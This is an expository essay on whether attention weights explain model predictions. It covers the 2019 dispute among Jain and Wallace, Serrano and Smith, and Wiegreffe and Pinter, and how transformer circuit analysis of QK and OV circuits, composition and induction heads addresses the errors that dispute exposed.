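# Attention patterns as evidence in transformer circuit analysis after the 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

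## Attention weights and the 2019 dispute over what they explain

Attention is a mechanism in neural networks that combines information from different positions in a text. It assigns each position a number, the attention weight, that sets how much the position contributes to the next step of the calculation. Attention came into language processing through machine translation in the mid-2010s and is now the central component of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The weights are easy to extract and there is one for every word, so researchers were soon displaying them as heat maps over the text and treating the words with the highest weights as the reasons for a model's output.

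In 2019 several researchers in natural language processing tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions and came to different conclusions. Their disagreement still matters because researchers in a later field, mechanistic interpretability, also use attention weights as evidence. They try to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, and some of their best-known findings rest partly on where a component attends. An induction head, for example, is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and attends to the word after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observed in *Mechanistic?* that mechanistic work still presents attention patterns as maps of which inputs matter, though more often with causal tests to support them.

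### From tokens to a weighted sum

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and later layers transform these vectors. A hidden state is the vector at a given position at some stage inside the network.

An attention layer takes the hidden states h₁ to h_T of a text with T tokens and gives each one a score, using a small learned function. A softmax function then makes the scores positive and scales them so that they add up to 1. The results are the attention weights, α₁ to α_T. Finally the layer multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds everything up:

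c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

The rest of the network receives only c.

Most of the models in the 2019 dispute were text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions and keeps a running memory of it. The hidden state at any position could therefore depend on all the words in the text. The attention layer pooled these states into one vector, and a final layer turned that vector into a prediction, such as "negative review".

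A transformer has many attention heads spread over many layers, and each head computes new weights at every position. The smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. On a text of 100 tokens, a classifier from the dispute produces 100 weights, while this GPT-2 model produces 144 tables of weights, one for each head. Each table, called the head's attention pattern, has 5,050 entries because a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The heads are also the only route by which information moves between positions in a transformer, whereas in the older classifiers a recurrent network had already moved it before attention was applied.

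### Attention against other measures of importance

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) starts from two properties that attention weights should have if they explain a prediction. The weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise the alternative weights could equally well be called the explanation.

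"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether attention weights correlate with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measure is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure, which is cruder, is how far the output moves when the word is deleted. For each text, the paper ranked the words by attention and by each of the other measures, then computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

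With a BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on IMDb film reviews. On 20 Newsgroups posts, which the model had to classify as baseball or hockey, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. Leave-one-out gave slightly lower figures on both datasets. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.67 on IMDb and to between 0.75 and 0.79 on the newsgroup posts.

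This contrast is the most informative result in the paper, because the attention mechanism was of the same type in both cases and only the hidden states it weighted differed. In a revised version posted after the conference, Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem came from computing weights over states that every word may have influenced and then displaying those weights over the original words. The revised correlations differ a little (0.37 on IMDb, for instance), but the gap between the two encoders remains.

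The low figures should be read with some caution because Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so disorder among hundreds of irrelevant words can hide agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which was clearly higher. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) avoided τ for this reason and used Pearson's correlation instead. On ordinary LSTMs, they found correlations between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDb and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, but as low as 0.16 on other datasets. The choice of statistic therefore explains some of the mismatch, probably much of it on 20 Newsgroups, but not all of it.

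In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked whether attention weights identify the important hidden states (the attention layer's own inputs), a weaker requirement than identifying the important words. They tested this by erasure, setting a chosen weight to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1, and rerunning the final classification.

Erasing the largest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights do carry some information, but the change was often tiny. In the main recurrent models, which typically attended over ten or fewer sentences, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 percent of test cases. This may be partly because documents often repeat their evidence. For example, a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it. The largest weight can then be on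 a sentence that is relevant but not necessary for the prediction.

Serrano and Smith next erased attention weights in order of ranked importance, highest first, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In some models with hundreds of attended tokens, the class changed only after the erasures had reached far into the small weights. The encoder affected this result too. When the model processed each word separately before the attention layer, far fewer erasures were enough, and attention ranked importance about as well as gradients or better.

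### Different weights, nearly the same output

Jain and Wallace also required that alternative attention weights change the prediction. To test this, they kept the hidden states of each text fixed, shuffled its attention weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. On many texts the prediction barely changed, even where one word had received most of the attention.

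"Attention is not Explanation" also used an optimiser to find attention weights as far as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small tolerance, 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The distance between two sets of weights was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and the search often came close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the trained model attended mainly to the word "waste", but the prediction stayed the same under adversarial weights that favoured "was". The exception was a task in which the model had to recognise diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Moving attention did change the prediction for positive cases, probably because a few words in those records almost always indicate diabetes.

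A two-position example makes the arithmetic plain. Let each hidden state be a single number, 1.00 at the first position and 0.98 at the second. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give

0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.998

and the reversed weights give

0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.982.

Swapping the weights reverses the heat map but changes the output by only 0.016, which is the shift in weight (0.8) times the difference between the two values (0.02). The change therefore shrinks to zero as the values converge. With values of 1.00 and −1.00, the same swap would take the output from 0.8 to −0.8. Both cases have the same weights, so one can tell them apart only by looking at the values the weights multiply.

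Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTM states resemble the first case. They measured the average cosine similarity between each hidden state of a text and the mean of all its states, which is 1 when all the states point the same way. Ordinary LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77 across the datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that pushed the states apart, accuracy stayed roughly level on most tasks, but shuffling the weights now changed the output considerably. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation also fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent. Shuffling had therefore had little effect largely because the hidden states of these networks were similar, and the same need not hold for a network whose positions hold very different vectors.

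### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected on two grounds to the experiments with alternative weights.

Their first objection was that attention is not independent of the rest of the model. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text. No one had shown that any single model would produce all these adversarial weights, and Jain and Wallace themselves had conceded that the attention module might be unlikely to produce them.

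The other objection was that an explanation need not be the only one. An average IMDb review in the data has 179 tokens, and a binary classifier reduces their 179 hidden states to one number. Many weightings will produce the same number, and their existence does not make the weighting the model used a false explanation. This is correct, but if several weightings would have worked equally well, one can no longer say that the model reached its prediction because it attended to a particular word, which is the claim most readers took from a heat map. Wiegreffe and Pinter granted that it is reasonable to require a unique explanation when the goal is to know which inputs were responsible for an output.

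They then proposed four tests of their own. The table gives results from two of them as F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing false alarms against misses and have a maximum of 1. SST is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences with sentiment labels. Diabetes and Anemia are tasks on hospital records. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simpler network that processes each word without its context.

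| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | MLP, uniform weights | MLP, own learned weights | MLP, weights from the LSTM | MLP, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

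The uniform-weights baseline is the simplest of the four tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the LSTM with equal weight on every position. On Diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned weights helped there. On SST it fell only from 0.831 to 0.822, and on the two news datasets, including 20 Newsgroups, by less than 0.01. They dropped the news datasets from the rest of their study, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens some of the most striking results against attention, because if a model does about as well without learned weights, we would expect shuffling them to have little effect.

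To measure how much attention weights vary with random initialization, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points. On SST the weights hardly changed, which makes the adversarial weights look unusual. On the negative cases in Diabetes the copies already disagreed widely, so finding adversarial weights far from the originals was less impressive there. That disagreement also counts against attention in a different way, since copies trained the same way should favor the same words if their attention weights explain the task.

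Wiegreffe and Pinter used the guided-MLP test to check whether trained attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They made an MLP combine its words using a fixed set of weights. On Diabetes, the MLP scored 0.753 with weights from the trained LSTM, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.503 with adversarial weights. The order was the same on IMDb and SST but not on Anemia, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed to its skewed labels and to the handful of words that decide most positive cases. The test is good evidence that trained weights are not arbitrary but mark words that help to predict the label. It is weaker evidence about what the LSTM did with those words, because it measures how much the weights help a different model.

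The adversarial weights in that test came from a stricter search than the original. Instead of choosing weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to match the first model's predictions while keeping its attention far away. They minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where the first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second is the divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the divergence counts. This model had to produce its strange weights with a single set of parameters for all texts, and it found less extreme alternatives than Jain and Wallace had. But it found some. On each of the four datasets in the table, an adversarial model matched the original's F1 score with an average divergence above 0.4, on the scale that ends near 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the result should give pause to anyone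 who wants one true explanation from attention. So the objection from alternative weights survived their reply in a weaker form.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The dispute was partly about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which inputs were responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that other researchers want only a reasonable reconstruction of the decision, and that for this purpose it isn't a problem if other reconstructions exist.

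In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on distinguishing plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. They warned that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that looks sensible but does not describe the model's reasoning. They also argued that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. By that standard, a heat map that highlights sensible words is not thereby shown to be faithful.

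Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) traced the tests of faithfulness back to assumptions that researchers had rarely stated. Jain and Wallace's experiments assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so a method that gives different explanations for the same decision must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Heat maps and erasure tests need a third assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. All three are open to doubt. For example, two networks can reach the same labels through different reasoning, and the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it.

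Jacovi and Goldberg also criticised the direction of the debate. Because an explanation simplifies the model, a critic who looks for an input where the two differ will always find one. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use.

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that anyone who wants to know which words mattered for a prediction should use a saliency method, such as the gradient measures above. Most such methods take account of the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in it, where the vectors may already have mixed in information from other words. Circuit analysis is part of a different project, the study of what attention does inside a model. Bastings and Filippova explicitly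 allowed for that project and gave as examples two 2019 papers on the functions of individual transformer heads.

The dispute over attention heat maps was never settled. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) introduced what was by then a sizeable literature, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found that the debate had neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. The central experiments are now dated. They used small recurrent models for text classification, a task in which attention matters less than in most. Bastings and Filippova noted that random attention weights barely hurt such classifiers, whereas uniform weights badly damage a translation model.

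Some researchers have since studied the question in transformers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, intervened on several language models, including GPT-2, to make them attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent in the models where they checked it, but the behaviour of GPT-2 and the smallest LLaMA model did not change as they had predicted. They checked the rise only at a distance of five tokens, and they applied the same intervention to every head in every layer. The result is therefore evidence against inferring importance from attention averaged over a whole model, but we can conclude little from it about a single head with a specific job.

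### Five errors to check later work against

The dispute revealed five errors that an analyst can make with attention weights. The grouping is an interpretation of the whole exchange, made with circuit analysis in mind, and none of the papers lists the errors in this form. An analysis can avoid some of them and still make others.

1. Taking weight for importance. A weight of 0.9 means that a position supplied nine tenths of the weighting in one sum. Whether the output depends on that position is a separate matter, and finding out takes an intervention such as Serrano and Smith's erasures.

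2. Taking a position for the word that stands there. By the time a model attends to a position, the vector there may hold information from anywhere in the text that the model can draw on. Both Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith saw attention agree much better with other measures once they removed the encoder that mixed the words. A transformer mixes positions again at every layer, so the risk is greater for a head in a late layer than for one in the first.

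3. Ignoring what is written. A head in a transformer transforms each vector before adding it to the sum, and the parameters that do this (the OV circuit) are separate from those that set the weights (the QK circuit). A weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes 0.5. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction from 2020 that takes the size of the transformed vectors into account. Size is still only part of it, since the direction of the vector determines which outputs become more likely.

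4. Assuming that the explanation is unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversaries matched the original models while attending elsewhere. An account that fits a model's behaviour may have rivals that fit equally well, and someone has to look for them before calling it the explanation.

5. Omitting baselines. It took a uniform-weights model to reveal that 20 Newsgroups was a poor test case, and eight retrained copies to show how much the weights vary by chance. For a claim about particular heads, the corresponding baseline is a matched control, in which the researcher makes the same intervention on randomly chosen heads of the same number or from the same layers.

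## The case that circuit analysis avoided the mistakes of 2019

An attention weight is one number in a longer calculation, and the heat maps criticized in 2019 showed only that number. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the whole calculation for some very small transformers. They derived both where a head attends and what it adds to the prediction from the learned parameters. Their paper is the best support for the view that circuit analysis avoided the earlier mistakes, and it includes a direct reply to the critics.

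The researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, made the problem manageable by studying simplified models. A standard transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each position separately. The simplified models had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

### What a head matches and what it writes

Each position in a transformer has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each attention head takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. We write x_j for the vector at position j. In the 2021 models, x_j typically had 768 entries, and each layer had 12 heads that worked internally with vectors of 64 entries.

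A head has four matrices of learned parameters. W_Q, W_K and W_V each convert a vector of 768 entries into one of 64, and W_O converts 64 entries back into 768. To find the attention weights at position i, the head computes a query, W_Q x_i, and a key, W_K x_j, for each position j up to i. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If the vectors x_1, x_2 and so on are the columns of a matrix x, one formula covers every pair of positions:

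A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

The raised T marks a transpose, which exchanges a matrix's rows and columns. A is the attention pattern, and its entry A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) includes two details that this version leaves implicit. The head divides the scores by the square root of its internal dimension (8 in these models), and a mask stops each position from attending to later ones.

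The other two matrices determine what the head does with the weights. It turns each x_j into a value, W_V x_j, adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and multiplies the sum by W_O. Since each weight is a single number, one can merge the two matrix multiplications:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The QK circuit is the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, and the OV circuit is W_OV = W_O W_V. They share no parameters, so reversing the sign of every number in W_O would leave the head's attention pattern unchanged on the same inputs but push the prediction the opposite way. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes "copy suppression" heads in GPT-2 small, which have a negative effect: they make a token they attend to less likely.

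### Exact contributions when the patterns are fixed

Connecting heads to predictions takes two more matrices. The embedding W_E turns a token into its starting vector. The unembedding W_U turns the final vector into logits, which are scores for every possible next token that a last softmax converts into probabilities. Let t_j be a column with one entry for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, all zero except for a 1 at the token in position j. Then x_j = W_E t_j, and a one-layer model's logits at position i are

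W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

where h runs over the heads. The first term predicts the next token from the current one alone, and the others are what the heads add.

If we run the model on a text, record every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, because the weights A^h_ij are now constants and every other factor is a fixed matrix. This remains true with a second layer. Its heads read sums of matrix products and multiply them by more fixed matrices, which gives a longer sum of the same kind. The softmax inside A was the only non-linear step apart from layer normalization, which rescales each vector before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues folded most of that operation into the neighboring matrices and treated the remaining scale factor as a reweighting of the terms.

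Because the function is linear, a prediction is an exact sum of contributions. In a one-layer model, the token at position j changes a logit through head h by the attention weight A^h_ij times one entry of the matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E, and an analyst can look up that entry.

This also shows how attention and gradients can disagree. With the attention weights held fixed, as Jain and Wallace held them, the gradient of a logit with respect to a word in a one-layer attention-only transformer is exactly the product above, summed over the heads. Rankings by attention and by gradient will therefore differ whenever the OV factor varies enough from word to word. The 2019 classifiers had a recurrent network before the attention layer, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but we should expect the same kind of mismatch.

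The parameters can also be used to predict a model's mistakes. A head in a one-layer model links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token, such as "keep", "in" and "mind". Its QK circuit depends on both the earlier and the current token, but its OV circuit depends only on the earlier one. So a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors. An explanation chosen for its plausibility would have missed them, because they make no sense to a human reader. That the circuit account predicts them is some evidence that it is faithful.

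### Three kinds of composition

With two layers, a head can use what an earlier head wrote. It can do so in three ways, one for each of the vectors it computes:

- In Q-composition, an earlier head's output contributes to the later head's query. This changes what the later head matches from the current position.
- In K-composition, an earlier head's output contributes to the later head's keys. This changes which earlier positions match.
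- In V-composition, an earlier head's output contributes to the later head's values. This changes what the later head moves once it has attended somewhere.

Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern, while V-composition chains two movements of information without changing it. Suppose a first-layer head at position 6 gives a weight of 0.8 to position 2, and a second-layer head at position 9 gives a weight of 0.9 to position 6. Information then travels from position 2 to position 9 with a combined weight of 0.72, although neither head's pattern links those two positions. Elhage and colleagues called such a pair a virtual attention head. Its pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits.

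To measure how strongly two heads compose, the researchers multiplied the relevant matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its parts. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the measure is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where the raised numbers identify the heads and the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They then subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shapes would give. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, K-composition with one first-layer head stood out. That head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads that drew on it turned out to be induction heads.

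### How an induction head finds the next token

An induction head completes the pattern "A B … A" with B. In the text "Mr Dursley said Mr", if each word is one token, A is "Mr" and B is "Dursley". At position 4, the model has to predict the next token.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the query "Mr" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | nothing useful, as no token came before | no |
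| 2 | Dursley | "Mr came before" | yes |
| 3 | said | "Dursley came before" | no |
| 4 | Mr | "said came before" | no |

In the first layer, the previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and copies information about "Mr" into the residual stream at position 2. The vector there now represents both "Dursley" and the fact that "Mr" came before it. It can hold both because a vector of 768 entries has room for many separate 64-dimensional signals.

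In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 computes a query from the token there, "Mr". Its keys come from the marks, so the key at position 2 represents "Mr" rather than "Dursley". The query matches this key, so position 2 gets a high score. If that score is 6 and the other three positions score 0, softmax gives position 2 a weight of 0.99.

The head's OV circuit then reads the token's own identity from position 2 and writes a vector that raises the logit of "Dursley". When the current token has not appeared earlier, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

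The matching step also has a compact formula. With an ideal previous-token head, the part of the score between positions i and j that depends on it is

t_iᵀ W t_{j−1}, where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E.

Head 1 is the previous-token head and head 2 is the induction head. W has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. If W's diagonal entries are large, the score is high exactly when the token before position j is the same as the token at position i.

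A one-layer model has no such term, since its keys can only represent the token at their own position. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, confirmed this by training attention-only models with one, two and three layers. They measured how much better each model predicted a random sequence when it was repeated. One-layer models gained almost nothing from the repetition, while the gain in deeper models rose from near zero to a large value after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 training steps.

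### Checks on the circuit

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the induction pattern on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, and they acknowledged that one familiar text could not show how the heads behave in general. They therefore gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which does not help on such a text, yet the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. This was a good test because the researchers started with a hypothesis and chose an input on which simpler explanations would fail. However, it tested only where the heads attended and did not show how they found the match.

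"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used the circuits' eigenvalues to test for copying and matching. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, which is negative if the direction reverses. For the full OV circuit W_U W_OV W_E, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which is roughly copying. For the matrix W in the matching formula, positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens match themselves. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both matrices.

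One could object that this test was circular, since the researchers had selected these heads for their K-composition and then tested the matrix that produces it. They replied that strong K-composition need not be positive, and that they had not used the OV circuit to select the heads. The reply is convincing, because K-composition was measured with a norm, which captures size but not sign.

Positive eigenvalues are still weaker than proof of copying, as the paper itself warned. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

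| | Input: token 1 | Input: token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on logit 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Effect on logit 2 | −2 | −1 |

A two-token matrix with diagonal entries 4 and −1 can have eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, even though token 2 lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues called positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, because they are unlikely to occur by chance and matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the matrices. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

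An ablation also tested whether the account had left out something important. The researchers had ignored virtual attention heads because no single one seemed strong, but many weak ones could have mattered together. They first ran the model to save its attention patterns. They then ran it again with those patterns forced, saving each head's output but adding zeros to the residual stream in its place. In the next run, they added the saved outputs instead. Those outputs came from heads that had read only the original token embeddings, so the result included every individual head but no V-composition, and so no virtual heads. The loss, a measure of prediction error, was close to the full model's.

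This ablation removed only V-composition. The forced attention patterns came from the intact model, so they still reflected what the previous-token head had contributed to the keys. The test therefore justified ignoring virtual heads in this model, but it did not show that the induction heads depend on the previous-token head. The evidence for that dependence came from the composition measure and the eigenvalues.

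The composition measure then turned out to have a bug. A shortcut in the team's software had rearranged the matrix products in a way that preserves eigenvalues but changes the Frobenius norm. As a result, the measure accidentally captured how far an induction head's query drew on the same directions that the previous-token head had written to. Because this is very close to what an induction circuit does, the faulty diagram showed that circuit clearly and hid other connections. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens. The main finding still held, but the circuit was more complex than the original diagram had shown.

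Even without the bug, the measure can miss connections. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, applied it to a two-layer attention-only model with two previous-token heads and a strong induction head. The measure gave a high score to only one of the two pairs formed by a previous-token head and the induction head. An alternative that compares the directions two heads use, ignoring the size of the parameters, gave high scores to both pairs and low scores to all others. In GPT-2 small, the two measures of K-composition had a rank correlation of 0.84 over all pairs of heads, but −0.11 among the pairs that either measure placed in its top 3 percent. The choice of measure can therefore change which connections an analyst regards as the strongest.

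Catruna and Radoi found direct evidence for the link by removing first-layer heads one at a time from diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the context on both sides. In the two-layer models, repetition raised the log-probability of the right token by about 3.5 to 3.9 nats on average (one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7). Removing the main previous-token head cut this gain by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the main next-token head had a similar effect. In the run they show in detail, removing any other first-layer head had a much smaller effect.

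They also built prompts in which the token to the left of the gap supported one answer and the token to the right supported another. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the right-hand token's answer, as the circuit implied. Their models also contained weaker heads that attended two tokens away, as in the corrected 2021 diagram.

### The reply to the critics of attention

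Elhage and colleagues discussed the criticism of attention as explanation under its own heading. They accepted that it is naive to read attention weights as token importance, and they offered their framework as a way to explain when this reading works and when it misleads in attention-only models.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" argues that when a head acts alone, its attention pattern is straightforward to interpret, and one can also compute its effect on the logits. This reading fails when heads compose, because a token then affects the prediction through several patterns. The paper's example is the induction circuit. The induction head's own pattern is very informative, and on a fair number of tokens one can explain the model's behavior by saying that the head attended to an earlier token and predicted that it would recur. The previous-token head's pattern, by contrast,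 shows attention to the previous token at every position, which suggests that the head helps to predict what comes next from the last two words. Only the K-composition reveals that it supplies the keys another head uses to find a match, perhaps hundreds of tokens later.

The claim about heads that act alone slightly overstates what attention patterns show. A pattern doesn't show whether a head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to, so interpreting even a solitary head requires its OV circuit. The framework provides that circuit, so the reply supports reading patterns together with the parameters, but not reading a heat map on its own.

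The same passage contains a remark about gradients that affects how to read the 2019 results. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so small changes in the scores hardly alter the attention weights. Because a gradient measures the effect of small changes, it attributes little importance to the key, and therefore to the token before the attended one, even though the head could not have found its target without it.

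A gradient can greatly underestimate how much an attention weight will change. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.99 and the others share the remaining 0.01. The slope of that weight with respect to its own score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If the score fell by 6, a linear estimate from that slope would give a drop of about 0.06, but the weight would fall from 0.99 to 0.20.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this failure in practice. They used gradients to estimate how much each component of the language model Pythia-12B mattered to a prediction, then compared the estimates with the effects of patching the components. The gradient method ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Most of these misses disappeared when the researchers recomputed the softmax exactly and used gradients only for the steps after it.

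Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the gradients left out any influence a word has on where the model attends. For "Mr Dursley said Mr", such a gradient would be large for "Dursley" and close to zero for the first "Mr", although the head would have nothing to match without the first "Mr". Disagreement between attention and these gradients is therefore weaker evidence against attention than it appears to be.

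"Attention is not Explanation" still provides evidence against treating attention weights as explanations, even though its gradient measure holds those weights fixed. Its leave-one-out measure lets the weights change when a word is deleted, and attention agreed with that measure no better than with gradients. The induction example also counts against using either the head's attention pattern or the fixed-attention gradient to judge a word's importance, since both give the first "Mr" almost no weight.

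### How far this answers the five errors

The method rules out the error of ignoring what a head writes, because computing a contribution to a logit requires the OV circuit. The calculation accounts for both the size and the direction of what the head writes.

The framework also distinguishes well between a position and the word at that position, provided the model has only attention layers. In such a model, the vector at any position is a sum of known terms, and an analyst can trace each term back to particular tokens. In the example, the induction head uses two separate facts from position 2, "Mr came before" for matching and "Dursley" for copying, and the parameters show which fact serves which purpose. Analysts have no comparable way to separate the words in a BiLSTM's hidden state.

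Circuit analysis only partly avoided the mistake of treating attention weight as importance. Multiplying a head's attention weight by its OV effect gives an exact contribution within one run, but it does not determine what would happen if the head were missing. Elhage and colleagues noted that a head may show no effect on some token because another head already has the same effect. Their ablations removed whole classes of paths, such as all V-composition, so they could not establish that a particular head was necessary. Later experiments by Catruna and Radoi provide that evidence for a related circuit.

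It is harder to settle whether the explanation is unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected that adversarial attention weights are chosen without regard to the parameters that produce a model's real weights. Circuit analysis addresses this objection because it studies those parameters, W_Q and W_K. An account of the QK circuit explains why the model attends as it does on any text, so weights chosen separately for each text are not a competing explanation.

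At least one rival mechanism can produce the same attention pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second "Mr" to the first and copies its position, 1. The induction head uses Q-composition to shift this position forward by one, so it attends to position 2. The pattern is the same as in the small models, but the mechanism doesn't use a previous-token head.

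Diffusion models use another variant. The token at the position to predict is hidden, so the induction head cannot use it as a query. Catruna and Radoi found that the neighboring tokens supply both the query and the key, which combines Q- and K-composition. An analyst who looked only at the induction head's attention would give the same explanation for all three circuits. Their parameters distinguish them, which supports examining the parameters rather than inferring a mechanism from an attention pattern.

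The parameters also do not always lead to a complete account. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used a stricter method to test hypotheses about one two-layer attention-only model. It confirmed which components and computations were important but did not produce a fully specific explanation of how the heads work.

The record on baselines is mixed too. Elhage and colleagues compared composition against random matrices and eigenvalues against chance, which is more than most users of heat maps had done. But they reverse-engineered only one two-layer model in detail and did not report matched controls for interventions on particular heads. Catruna and Radoi found the same organization in six models, half with two layers and half with three. The heads that filled each role differed between runs, but the shared organization suggests that the circuit is not an accident of one training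 run.

### The dependence on small models

Much of this case depends on leaving out the MLP layers. An MLP applies a non-linear function to each position's vector, so with MLPs included, fixing the attention patterns no longer makes the logits linear in the tokens. The vector at a position is no longer a sum of terms traceable to individual words, and it again becomes possible to confuse a position with its word.

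Elhage and colleagues called their omission of MLP layers a major weakness. They estimated that studying attention alone could explain less than a third of a standard transformer, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of its parameters and many heads interact with them. But they also reported that large models contain many induction heads built on K-composition with a previous-token head, and that some circuits in those models involve only heads and embeddings. Their method can apply to such circuits even when it can't explain the whole model.

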